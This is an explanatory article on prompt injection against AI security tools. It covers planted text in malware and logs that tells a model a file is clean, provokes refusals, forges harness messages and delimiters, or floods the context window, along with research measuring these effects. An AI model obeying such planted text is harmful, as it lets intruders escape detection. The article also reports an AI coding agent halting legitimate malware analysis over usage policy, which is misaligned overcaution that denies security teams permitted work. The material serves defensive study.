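# Prompt injection against AI security tools, and how threat intelligence about it is shared

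## How text in security evidence can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its operator's. Security teams now give language models much of the material they used to read themselves, such as malware, server logs, suspicious emails and reports on hacking groups, and attackers write a good part of that material. An intruder can leave a sentence in a script or a web request. The model then reads that sentence along with the team's question and may follow it as an instruction.

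### Where language models sit in security work

Most large organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the organisation for attacks and responds to them. Laptops, servers, firewalls and cloud accounts produce logs, and a security information and event management (SIEM) system collects and searches these logs and the alerts from detection rules. Many alerts are false alarms, so analysts begin with triage, sorting the alerts that need attention from those that do not. Malware analysts take suspicious programs apart to find out what they do. Threat intelligence analysts gather and exchange knowledge about attackers, in forms ranging from long written reports to indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a file hash or a domain name, that other organisations can search for.

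Language models are now used in all of these jobs, and vendors have gone furthest with triage. Microsoft sells a Security Alert Triage Agent as part of Defender. The agent starts automatically when a supported alert appears, evaluates the evidence and records a verdict with its reasons. It resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves incidents it judges malicious open for a human analyst. The version for emails that staff report as phishing became generally available in November 2025, when Microsoft claimed that it identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts. The versions for cloud and identity alerts are in preview.

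Google's counterpart is its Triage and Investigation agent, which can also help automate closing alerts. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), who both work for Google, reported in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that it had investigated over 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. These are the company's own figures. The same platform has a widget that summarizes a case and suggests how to resolve it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini in Google SecOps overview*. Google also has a Detection Engineering agent in preview, which writes detection rules from sources including threat intelligence reports, automated malware analysis and blogs.

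Malware analysis has changed in a similar way. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), published by Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes pipelines that extract the text from a suspicious file and submit it to a language model for a verdict or for help with reverse engineering. Fetterman finds these pipelines increasingly common in commercial and open-source tools. The term "AI analyst" covers all of these tools, which use a language model to read security evidence and return a verdict, a summary or a recommendation.

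### From a web request to a verdict

Suppose an attacker probes a shop's website with a request meant to exploit its database. The request contains a web address and a user-agent field, which normally holds the browser's name and version. The attacker chooses every character of both. The web server writes them into its log, and the SIEM collects the log.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, pulls a batch of entries out of the SIEM and turns them into plain text. In the simplest design that Pandey and Bhujang tested in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), each entry becomes a series of field names and values. For a suspicious file, the harness would extract readable strings, comments or source code instead. It then joins this text to the tool maker's instructions and sends everything to the model as one prompt. The model returns a label, a summary or a recommendation. The harness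 may then close the alert or pass it on, or an analyst may read the summary and decide which incident to open first.

Every component in this chain has worked as designed. The odd sentence in the user-agent field did nothing to the web server. Planted text (the words an attacker puts into evidence for a model to read) does not need to affect the machine under attack. In a script, it can sit in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program but the harness still extracts.

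### One stream of tokens

A model can mistake a log entry for an instruction because it receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The harness can add role tags to mark which parts of the sequence are the operator's instructions, the user's question and the output of a tool. Developers train models to give each role a different authority. A model should use the content of a web page or a log as information and never follow it as an instruction. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and whether the model follows this rule depends on what it learned in training.

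In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how role tags affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. The classifier identified the model's private reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. When they removed all the tags, the figure was 83%. When they put the entire conversation inside user tags, which should have marked every word as the user's, it was still 85%. The model's internal representation of the role therefore depended on how the text sounded, even when the tags contradicted it.

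Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a secret file. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time when it measured the most. This is a correlation, but a further experiment gives stronger evidence of a cause. They took forged reasoning that had led models to comply and reworded it to remove the target model's characteristic style while keeping the argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. An AI analyst may therefore give a log field written like a note from the head of the SOC some of the weight it would give a real one.

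*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data? (2024)* defines a formal measure of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. It treats a model g as taking two arguments, a task s and data d, and adds a short probe string x, which can be an instruction. One run adds the probe to the task, g(s + x, d), and another adds it to the data, g(s, x + d). The separation score measures how far the two output distributions differ. The score is zero if the model acts on x in the same way in both positions, and it should be large if the model never treats data as instructions.

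A high score would still not be quite enough for security work. An instruction addressed to an AI has no legitimate reason to be in a log field, so a good AI analyst should report it as a sign of attack as well as decline to obey it.

### Direct and indirect injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that the language model GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence into French, would abandon the translation if the sentence told it to ignore the directions and print something else. The next day, Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building products the same way, by adding a user's text to a prewritten prompt, and gave the weakness its usual name, "prompt injection". He has since credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the phrase that May. The security company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately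 to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Preamble found the flaw in classification tasks, which are also what an AI analyst performs in triage.

In Goodside's example the person typing is the attacker, which makes the injection direct. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. The attacker has no access to the application and puts the instruction into data that the application will later process. Most of the paper's examples concerned search assistants and email clients, but its list of delivery routes already included emails sent to automated spam detection.

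Security evidence suits indirect prompt injection unusually well. On the open web, an attacker has to get text onto a page that an assistant will happen to retrieve, whereas a SOC collects the attacker's text as a matter of policy. Pandey and Bhujang list log fields that an outsider can fill, including user agents, web addresses, domain-name queries and the usernames in failed logins. They note that delivery takes no extra effort because the defender logs hostile traffic by design. One request can carry both the intrusion and the instruction to overlook it. The attacker they describe has no credentials or access to the internal network, and knows only that a language model will process the logs at some point. A malware author controls even more of the evidence, because they write the whole file.

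Defenders also cannot avoid the problem by keeping strangers' text away from an AI analyst, because examining hostile material is its job. A company could, by contrast, forbid its office assistant to open documents from unknown senders and lose little.

### Jailbreaks and adversarial examples

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, which Willison (2024) has complained about. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text in one prompt (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) treat the two as separate steps of an attack. Injection puts the attacker's words into the prompt, and a jailbreak overcomes any refusal to act on them. They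 add that injection alone may be enough when the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway. This is normally the case in triage, where "benign" is one of the answers an AI analyst is meant to give, so an attacker who wants that answer has no safety filter to defeat.

Adversarial examples come from older research on machine learning. The attacker alters an input, usually with an optimisation algorithm, until a classifier gets it wrong, and the alteration need not mean anything to a human reader. Willison mentions one variety, the universal adversarial trigger, a sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen prediction whatever input it accompanies. Prompt injection can use ordinary sentences. Greshake and colleagues stress that it takes less skill and money, and almost no knowledge of the model or control over it. A malware author can write a plausible comment in a minute.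 The two techniques overlap, though, since an attacker could also paste a computed string into a log field.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program inserts whatever a visitor types as a username directly into its query, so a malicious visitor can type a username that ends the query early and adds a command, such as one that deletes a table. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the username separately, so the database software never interprets the username as a command. Willison at first hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if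 not impossible, on the current architecture.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, considers comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it leads engineers to expect the wrong kind of remedy. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, mark the data as data, or try to detect attacks, but each of these adds the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

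He suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable" one and concludes that designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

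Brodt and colleagues also reject the SQL analogy, but because it understates the problem. Their table lists the same root cause for both attacks, the missing separation between instructions and data. However, SQL injection mostly affects the database, whereas an injected prompt can draw on every permission and tool the application has. Prompt injection is also less predictable, because the same prompt may work on one run and fail on the next. This is compatible with David C's argument. Joining strings to make a prompt is the same mistake as joining them to make a query, but programmers have another way to do it only for the query. His doubt that a full remedy will ever arrive is a judgement about current models. The measurements by Ye and colleagues support it for the models they examined, but do not settle whether a differently trained model could keep roles apart.

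### What an attacker can gain

The simplest aim of an injection is to make the model label something malicious as benign. Researchers measure success by the suppression rate, the share of malicious items that the model labels benign. The effect of a wrong label depends on what the surrounding software does with it. In the workflow that Microsoft documents, the agent resolves alerts it judges false and leaves those it judges real open for a person, so if it mistakes a real attack for a false alarm, no analyst has to review the alert. Analysts can still inspect the agent's reasoning and reverse its verdict, and none of this is evidence that anyone has fooled the product.

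Other attackers try to make the model refuse to answer. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that opens with a long comment about nuclear and biological weapons. The comment is a refusal trigger, which is text on a forbidden subject meant to make the model stop its analysis. Unlike a jailbreak, it relies on the model's safety training working. The attacker gains little if the harness sends failed analyses to a person, but if it drops them or records them as "nothing found", a refusal helps the attacker nearly as much as a false verdict.

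A softened summary is harder to notice. The model can leave out the attack, describe it as routine traffic or recommend no action, without necessarily stating anything false. Pandey and Bhujang warn that a monitor that looks only for wrong labels would miss nearly all the successful injections in their summarisation tests. An analyst who uses the summary to decide what to read next may never see the log entry that contradicts it.

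Planted text could also waste analysts' time. Greshake and colleagues foresaw attacks on availability, in which an injected prompt makes the model useless to its user. In a SOC, text that makes harmless events look alarming could have the same result, because the tool would add to the analysts' queue instead of reducing it. The delay alone can help an intruder who is already inside the network and needs a few more hours.

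An attacker can achieve all of these aims even against a tool that can only write an answer. If the tool is an agent with permissions, the attacker may also get it to act with its own privileges. Microsoft's agent needs permission to read email content and manage alerts so that it can triage phishing reports. Google is previewing automation that combines agents with fixed response procedures to help contain attacks, with analysts controlling high-impact steps. David C puts the maximum harm at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. When an agent reads text from an intruder's web request or malware, the security team can therefore ask whether it would give that intruder the agent's account.

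## Text planted in malware to mislead an AI analyst

Since early 2025, researchers have found malware containing text meant for a language model to read. This text does nothing when the program runs. Some malware authors use it to tell the model that the file is safe, or to get the model to refuse to analyze it. Others forge messages from the analysis software or fill up the amount of text the model can read at once. Several of the samples come from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have many antivirus programs scan it. Researchers therefore often know when someone uploaded a sample, but not who wrote it or whether it reached a victim.

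### Vouching for the file

The oldest known sample is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 in PowerShell, the command language of Windows. It is a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands on it. According to Fetterman, its author hid the network connection behind variables named after fruit and put a two-line comment at the top. In the comment, the author tells language models that they need not analyse the file because it only generates the prime numbers from 1 to 1,000, although the script contains no code that does this.

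The comment about prime numbers is closer to a lie than to an instruction. Most code comments accurately explain what the code does, so a model that summarises code has good reason to rely on them. It could repeat the false story without treating any part of the comment as an instruction. An AI analyst that compares the comment with the code should notice the mismatch, at least in a script this short.

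Someone anonymously uploaded the malware sample usually known as Skynet to VirusTotal from the Netherlands in early June 2025, and the security company Check Point published its findings that month. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, the program contains a string that tells the model to forget its earlier instructions and act as a calculator on the code that follows. The string also tells the model to confirm that it has understood by replying with a fixed phrase saying it detected no malware. A model that complied would give this verdict without judging the file, and a harness that searches the answer for such a phrase could record a clean result.

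The rest of Skynet looked unfinished. Parts of the code did not work, and the program printed information about the computer that a finished version would have sent to a server. It did include Tor, the anonymous network software, and several checks for sandboxes, the isolated machines on which defenders run suspicious programs. Check Point thought it might be a test run, a specialised component or an early experiment. When Check Point's researchers ran the file through their own analysis system, which combines a model with reverse-engineering tools, the model classified it as malicious, and its output included the statement that "the binary attempts a prompt injection attack".

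In March 2026, Cloudflare found similar attempts in scripts that customers had uploaded to Workers, a service that runs them on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes the planted text as "Notice to AI" lures, blocks of comments that present a script as safe. Unlike FRUITSHELL's author, who wrote for whichever model might read the file, someone who uploads a malicious script to Workers knows which company will inspect it and can upload another version if the first one disappears.

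### How FRUITSHELL's comment spread

FRUITSHELL may have begun as a demonstration. Assured (2025) describes it as publicly available, and the copy that Fetterman links to is in an open code repository, under a file name dated January 2025. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one text for suppressing AI analysis to a named red team instructor, someone who teaches security staff to attack their own organisation as a test. The article does not identify the text, but FRUITSHELL's comment fits the description. Even if FRUITSHELL began as a demonstration, Google's threat intelligence group has reported attackers using it in the wild.

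In the 15 months after the first upload to VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different actors. None of the nine is a version of FRUITSHELL, so their developers had to copy the comment on purpose, whereas someone modifying FRUITSHELL could have inherited it without noticing. The scripts include an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL, so beginners are not the only ones using the comment.

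Fetterman's full record covers 84 samples, which Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026 and sorted into four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. MANTLEMAZE is much more sophisticated than a reverse shell with a comment added. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) explains that the attackers behind it disable the security software on the victim's computer by abusing vulnerable drivers, which run in the most privileged part of the operating system. Attackers with those skills can add planted text with little extra effort.

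The count of 84 is weak evidence of how common the practice is. It is tiny compared with the amount of malware that antivirus companies collect, and it depends on what Talos looked for. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) lists a search filter for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. Such a filter should find a comment that greets an AI more easily than a block of fake error messages that never mentions one.

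Fetterman also argues that planted text must always be in plain text, and that defenders can therefore always detect it. This is convincing for a harness that only extracts readable strings, because a message that isn't readable in the file never reaches the model. But some AI analysts can also decode or unpack parts of a file, and they might find a message that a search of the original file would miss.

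### Provoking a refusal

In June 2026, attackers put text meant to trigger AI refusals into malicious packages on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code. *macOS.Gaslight*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, calls the payload Hades. The antivirus company ESET has summarised what two other firms found. Socket found fabricated system instructions and text on forbidden subjects placed before the malicious JavaScript. StepSecurity, which investigated the same broader campaign, found a prompt telling any model that read the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

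These requests conflict, since a model that refuses to answer cannot also declare the package clean. The attackers gain from either outcome as long as nobody examines the package afterwards. The spyware that Schneier on Security described on 24 June follows the same pattern, with a long comment about nuclear and biological weapons. The post calls the trick practical against "naive LLM-first triage systems" but says older methods still work. A YARA rule, for example, searches a file for known patterns, and the comment does not stop it from finding them.

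The clearest link between a refusal trigger and a real attack comes from Ukraine. ESET found a script there, written in the old Windows language VBScript, to which the attacker had added a comment asking for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. It announced the find on X in late August 2026, as Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reported, and published a longer account in September.

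ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099 because the script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that fetches further malware and that only this group uses. UAC-0099 is aligned with Russia and usually targets transport and energy. It breaks into networks and has passed promising targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group with links to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, had already described the infection chain in July.

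In other recent attacks, UAC-0099 checked whether the victim's computer was running IDA, a tool for taking programs apart, or Wireshark, which records network traffic. ESET sees the comment as a sign that the group now expects to encounter AI systems too. This reading seems fair, because the comment has no other use. We cannot tell from the comment whether the group knew of a particular AI scanner at its target or had only heard that such scanners exist.

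ESET expects the trick to make a scanner stop before it reaches the malicious code further down. This would happen if the harness sent the file to the model in pieces and stopped after the first refusal. If it sent the whole file at once, the model would receive the malicious code too, but would refuse the whole request. In both cases, the harness would get no verdict.

An attacker who plants text to trigger a refusal is encouraging something models sometimes do with security work anyway. eShard, a software security company, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stopped one of the company's analyses with an error message citing Anthropic's usage policy, along with advice to edit the request, start a new session or switch to another model. A person can do any of these in a minute, but an automated pipeline may treat the error like a dropped connection, retry a few times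 and move on to the next file. Cisco Talos, in *the story behind the intelligence*, lists what it calls the AI "safety penalty" among the growing obstacles for security teams.

The usual advice to keep instructions and data apart is also less effective against refusal triggers. A model could treat the whole comment as data, obey none of it and still decline to discuss a file that contains it. A developer who makes a model refuse more readily, to protect against jailbreaks, may also make it easier for an attacker to stop the model from analysing malware in a SOC. The model would need to recognise that a request in a malware sample doesn't come from anyone it is working for, and that describing the sample does not fulfil the request.

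According to SentinelLABS, leaked code from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through the JavaScript package registry npm, contained an "Anthropic Magic String" intended to stop Claude Code from analysing the worm. The name suggests a fixed sequence of characters that Anthropic's systems react to, rather than text about a forbidden subject that the model has to assess. Such a string would be useless against another company's model, and defenders could find it with an ordinary text search. SentinelLABS mentions the string only in passing and does not say who found it or whether it worked.

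### Forging the harness's own messages

In early June 2026, an update to XProtect, macOS's built-in malware scanner, led SentinelLABS to a Mac program uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May. The researchers named it macOS.Gaslight. It contains code to steal browser data, command histories and the file where macOS stores passwords, and it receives instructions through Telegram. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, because Apple's XProtect rule for detecting the program belongs to a series that the researchers associate with North Korean malware.

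Gaslight's author did little to obstruct conventional analysis but included a 3.5-kilobyte block of text with 38 short, fake system messages. Some report an expired access token, a lack of memory or disk space, or an operation that has failed repeatedly. Others warn of injection vulnerabilities and of problems that a code scanner has supposedly flagged. SentinelLABS concludes that the author wanted the model to abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to do it.

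Gaslight differs from Skynet in how its author packaged these messages. A harness has to show the model where the sample begins and ends. It may put the sample inside a Markdown fence (a pair of lines that mark off a block of quoted text) or between delimiters such as the word DATA in double curly brackets. The operator instructs the model to treat everything between these markers as evidence. Gaslight's author copied both kinds of marker into the program. When a harness pastes the program's text into its prompt, the model may mistake a copied marker for the end of the evidence and treat the lines after it as a message from the harness.

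An instruction like the one in Skynet is still part of the evidence, so a model trained never to obey evidence can reject it, however forcefully it is worded. A forged delimiter defeats this rule if the model mistakes the attacker's text for a message from the harness, because its developers trained it to act on those messages. The malicious username in an SQL injection works in much the same way, since the database treats part of the username as a command.

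The messages also differ from an order in their content, because Gaslight's author can describe an emergency and let the model conclude that it should stop. An agent that works with tools receives error reports all the time, and stopping is a sensible response to an expired token or a full disk. A model that has learned to ignore commands in its data may not have learned to doubt false reports about the state of its own session. A filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" would probably miss these messages too. A single error might only lead the agent to try again, but 38 messages can make the whole session seem to be failing.

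For this to work fully, the malware author has to guess which delimiters the harness uses, and SentinelLABS does not name a product that uses these. If the guess is wrong, the forged delimiters would sit inside the real ones. They might still have some effect, because style easily outweighed the role tags in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

Talos has seen a related technique that Cadieux calls "template spraying" and describes as an advanced way to trick specific language models. The name presumably refers to chat templates, the patterns of role tags that developers use when they train a model. If so, these malware authors are imitating tags that the model has learned, which are easier to look up than a security company's private delimiters. They also have to know or guess which model the company uses.

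### Filling the context window

A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. ESET describes an npm package whose main JavaScript file repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. At about five tokens each, 40,000 repetitions would come to some 200,000 tokens, enough to fill the context window of some models. ESET does not name the package or the researchers who found it.

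The effect depends on how the harness handles long files. If it cuts the file off at a fixed length, the model sees only the repeated phrase and may truthfully report that it found nothing malicious. If it splits the file into pieces, someone has to pay for the model to read thousands of lines of the phrase before it reaches the code that matters. The phrase contains no instruction, so this is not prompt injection in the strict sense. It is included here because the malware's author evidently had a language model in mind. The phrase is a stock reply of overly agreeable chatbots, and a traditional scanner could search the whole file regardless of its length.

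A large file can also mislead an AI analyst, even if it contains no text written for one. Cloudflare found in its tests that very large scripts hid malicious code better than any comment did, because ordinary software libraries took up most of the context window. Many honest programmers bundle such libraries with their code, so a large file is much weaker evidence of intent than a comment addressed to an AI.

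ESET lists further tricks that it considers possible, without citing samples. Attackers could structure a file so that a tool parses only part of it, or make malicious code look like confidential information that the model should leave alone. They could also buy time by steering an agent towards steps that require a person's approval, which is a common safety measure.

### Which sample came first

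Check Point called its June 2025 sample the first documented case of malware with a prompt injection for evading AI detection. Fetterman gives that place to FRUITSHELL, which is about five months older. Both can be right, because FRUITSHELL became widely known only when Google included it in a November 2025 report on AI and malware, after Check Point had published. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) covered Google's report. SentinelLABS also credits Check Point with the first public description, though it calls the Windows sample a proof of concept.

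Google's report may have added to the confusion by presenting FRUITSHELL alongside four other families with "AI-powered" abilities. One of these, PROMPTSTEAL, uses a language model to write commands while it runs. FRUITSHELL uses no AI, but its author expects somebody else's model to read the file. Talos claims that CLOSEDQUORUM, a program that lets four commercial models vote on its next step, is the first of its kind. That claim also concerns malware that uses AI, so it does not compete with either of the other claims.

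A looser definition would also include malware that misleads an AI system without addressing it in words. Intezer's *Babble Babble Babble Babble Babble Babble BabbleLoader* describes malware full of junk code that can lead an AI system to predict actions the program never performs. In this way, BabbleLoader resembles the older adversarial examples.

The refusal triggers in the Hades packages appeared about two months before ESET announced GuardBreaker, but neither date shows when the attackers first had the idea. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* warns that many announcements of "first-ever AI malware" concern narrow demonstrations with little clear real-world effect. Skynet fits this description well. GuardBreaker was not the first of its kind, but it has a better claim to importance because it came from a group in the middle of an attack.

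### Whether any of it has worked

The reports establish that the malware's authors meant to mislead an AI analyst, because text that addresses an AI and has no function in the program is hard to explain in any other way. Fetterman also concludes that attackers believe AI analysts are in use where their malware ends up. That may be too strong for some attackers, who might add a comment on the off chance that an AI reads it, since doing so takes almost no effort.

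None of these reports shows that planted text in a real sample defeated a named security product. Skynet failed in the one test that Check Point describes. SentinelLABS inferred Gaslight's purpose from the text inside it and reports no test against a triage tool. ESET explains what GuardBreaker was meant to do to a scanner but does not claim that it stopped a scanner in Ukraine. Cloudflare found attempts against its own system, then measured the effect of comments that its own researchers had inserted. In Talos's tests, the best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

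According to the Gaslight report, none of the static engines on VirusTotal detected the file in late June, a month after the upload. These engines look for known patterns in a program and do not take instructions from text, so the 38 messages cannot be the reason, and Gaslight's author had evaded the engines by other means.

The lack of a confirmed success doesn't show that planted text has never worked, because researchers can describe only the samples they have caught. If planted text persuaded an AI analyst to close an alert and nobody looked at the file again, there would be nothing to report. But not every sample on VirusTotal was part of an attack. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 pieces of malware that involve AI in some way, from fake AI brands to programs that run on a model's decisions, and found only 12 of them on computers that the company's software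 protects (*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, 2026). Most of the rest were proofs of concept, security tests and uploads by researchers. Unit 42 did not count planted text separately, but FRUITSHELL and Skynet both show how a file of that sort can enter the record.

GuardBreaker appears to be the newest publicly reported sample aimed at an AI analyst. Talos published its account in October 2026, but the latest samples in it date from July. In November, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) described five malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the main campaign, attackers hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model files and later altered the chat template so that the model would print the command for unpacking the trojan. A second campaign hijacked coding agents. These attacks target people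 who download a model and trust its output.

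## How often planted text changes an AI verdict on code

In October 2026, Talos reported that the best techniques for evading AI analysis steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of its test runs. The average across all techniques is presumably lower. Fetterman calls such evasion easy to add but "inconsistently impactful". The 35% figure counts runs rather than files, and a model can give different answers about the same file in different runs. The figure may also include refusals, which can favour the attacker even though the model never labels the malware benign, so it is not necessarily a suppression rate.

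When planted text changes a verdict only some of the time, a single trial is weak evidence of whether it works. Check Point's system flagged Skynet despite its planted text, but a technique that works in 35% of runs would still fail about two times in three.

A vendor's demonstration had the opposite result but provides equally limited evidence. In *Bypassing AI Malware Analysis with Prompt Injection*, an article for the security company Pangea, Melo (2025) describes a simple calculator that opened a reverse shell whenever the user added two numbers. Google's coding assistant gemini-cli warned about the shell at first, but missed it after Melo planted text at the top of the code. GitHub Copilot also missed the shell. Melo gives no success rates, and both products are general coding assistants. Melo says any basic malware analysis tool should detect the program.

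### Comments added to malicious scripts

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) covers far more trials, with 18,400 calls to seven models identified only as "frontier" or "non-frontier". The company's researchers took 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, added "Notice to AI" comments like those its customers had used, and asked the models to judge versions with one to more than a thousand comments. Without added comments, the models detected an average of 67.3% of the scripts. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and rose to 99% when they made up more than a quarter.

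File size could produce much of this pattern, so it is weak evidence that subtle comments work and loud ones backfire. The models caught nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without comments. Twenty comments make up a much smaller share of a long file than of a short one, so the group with less than 1% comments would mostly contain long files. Its average detection rate would be low even if the models ignored every comment.

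The results for individual models are better evidence. As few as 20 comments lowered one non-frontier model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Another flagged 91% of the scripts when they contained 1,000 comments, apparently because the repetition looked fraudulent. A few comments barely changed a frontier model's detection rate, but 1,000 raised it from 67% to 76%. The effect of the comments' language also varied by model. Russian comments raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points.

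At 1,000 comments or more, some frontier models stopped following the required answer format and returned garbled text or refusals. Cloudflare left malformed responses out of its comparison of comment shares. This makes sense for measuring the models' judgement, but a pipeline that blocks a script only after an explicit "malicious" verdict would let these scripts through, and the detection rate does not include these successful attacks.

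### Fixed comments on vulnerable code

Most of the controlled studies concern a related task, finding vulnerabilities. In these studies, the code contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit later, rather than anything openly malicious, and a dishonest contributor adds a comment to explain the mistake away.

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that hostile comments in code had almost no effect on whether AI models detected its flaws. Thornton wrote 100 samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw, and changed only the comments. The hostile comments claimed, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. Without comments, five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, found 89–96% of the flaws, and three open models found 53–72%. With hostile comments, the largest drop was about 4 percentage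 points, for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the weakest model, improved by 5 points.

Thornton used McNemar's test, which considers only the samples whose result changed, to check whether these changes could be due to chance. If the comments had no effect, about as many flaws should go from found to missed as from missed to found. Across the five commercial models, 14 went from found to missed and 13 went the other way. No model's result was close to statistical significance.

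Thornton counts the 14 as "induced misses" and adds 14 more from tests with two other prompts. But Thornton ran each combination of model, sample and prompt only once, so some of these misses would probably have happened without a hostile comment. On 30 of the samples, Thornton also tried more elaborate deceptions, including forged review records and citations of real security standards, but these worked no better than the simple ones.

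The scoring may have hidden some successful attacks. It counted a flaw as found if the model's response contained a relevant keyword, so a model could get credit for finding SQL injection by repeating a comment that said there was none. When Thornton checked 14 responses to the elaborate comments, one repeated a comment in this way.

### Comments rewritten until they work

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) let the attacker learn from the detector's answers, and success rates rose above 90%. Their main test used 125 null-pointer dereferences, a common C and C++ bug in which the program tries to use an empty memory address and usually crashes. They based the coding tasks on real bugs that developers had fixed, and had a model write new code with the same kind of bug. They then ran four vulnerability detectors from earlier research.

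The attacking model reads the detector's explanation and looks for an assumption the verdict depends on. It then writes a comment that makes a false claim about that assumption, usually involving code the detector cannot see. It presents the claim in ten styles, from a short developer's note to invented output from a code analysis tool. If all ten fail, it revises them for up to five rounds. For comparison, Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested a single fixed comment stating that the pointer was safe. The table shows how often a detector that had found the bug in code without the planted comment changed its verdict to safe when the comment was added.

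| Detector | Underlying model | Fixed comment | Adaptive comments | Adaptive comments, with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 17.3% | 100% | 99.0% |

The fixed comment was tried once, while the adaptive attack counted as a success if any of up to 60 comments worked. The detectors' verdicts also varied without an attack. In code with no planted comments, VulTrial found 105 of the 125 bugs in one set of runs and 98 in another. With dozens of attempts, some verdicts would change by chance.

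Comparing single attempts is fairer. The fixed comment changed about 9% of verdicts across the four detectors, whereas the first draft of a tailored comment changed between 15% and 37%, depending on its style. So tailoring helps, but much of the rise to 90% and above comes from repeated attempts. The most successful style was a fake step-by-step security analysis, and invented test results did worse than a plain note. In the examples Wu and Nita-Rotaru print, the detectors' explanations repeat the invented evidence as the reason for the new verdict, which is unlikely to be chance.

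The attack also worked on use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. It changed between 73% and 100% of the correct verdicts on these bugs. But the attacker had a local copy of each detector, could query it freely and could read its reasoning. The underlying models were also small or, in GPT-4o's case, about two years old.

### Deceiving a model that reads compiled programs

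Malware usually arrives as a compiled program, and compilers discard comments. Crawford, Phillips and McClure, in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, put their planted text in a string that remained in the finished program. They targeted a language model connected to Ghidra, a tool that turns a compiled program back into readable code. The middle of the string imitated Ghidra's output for a different program. They surrounded it with instructions to disregard the real output as faulty and analyse the imitation.

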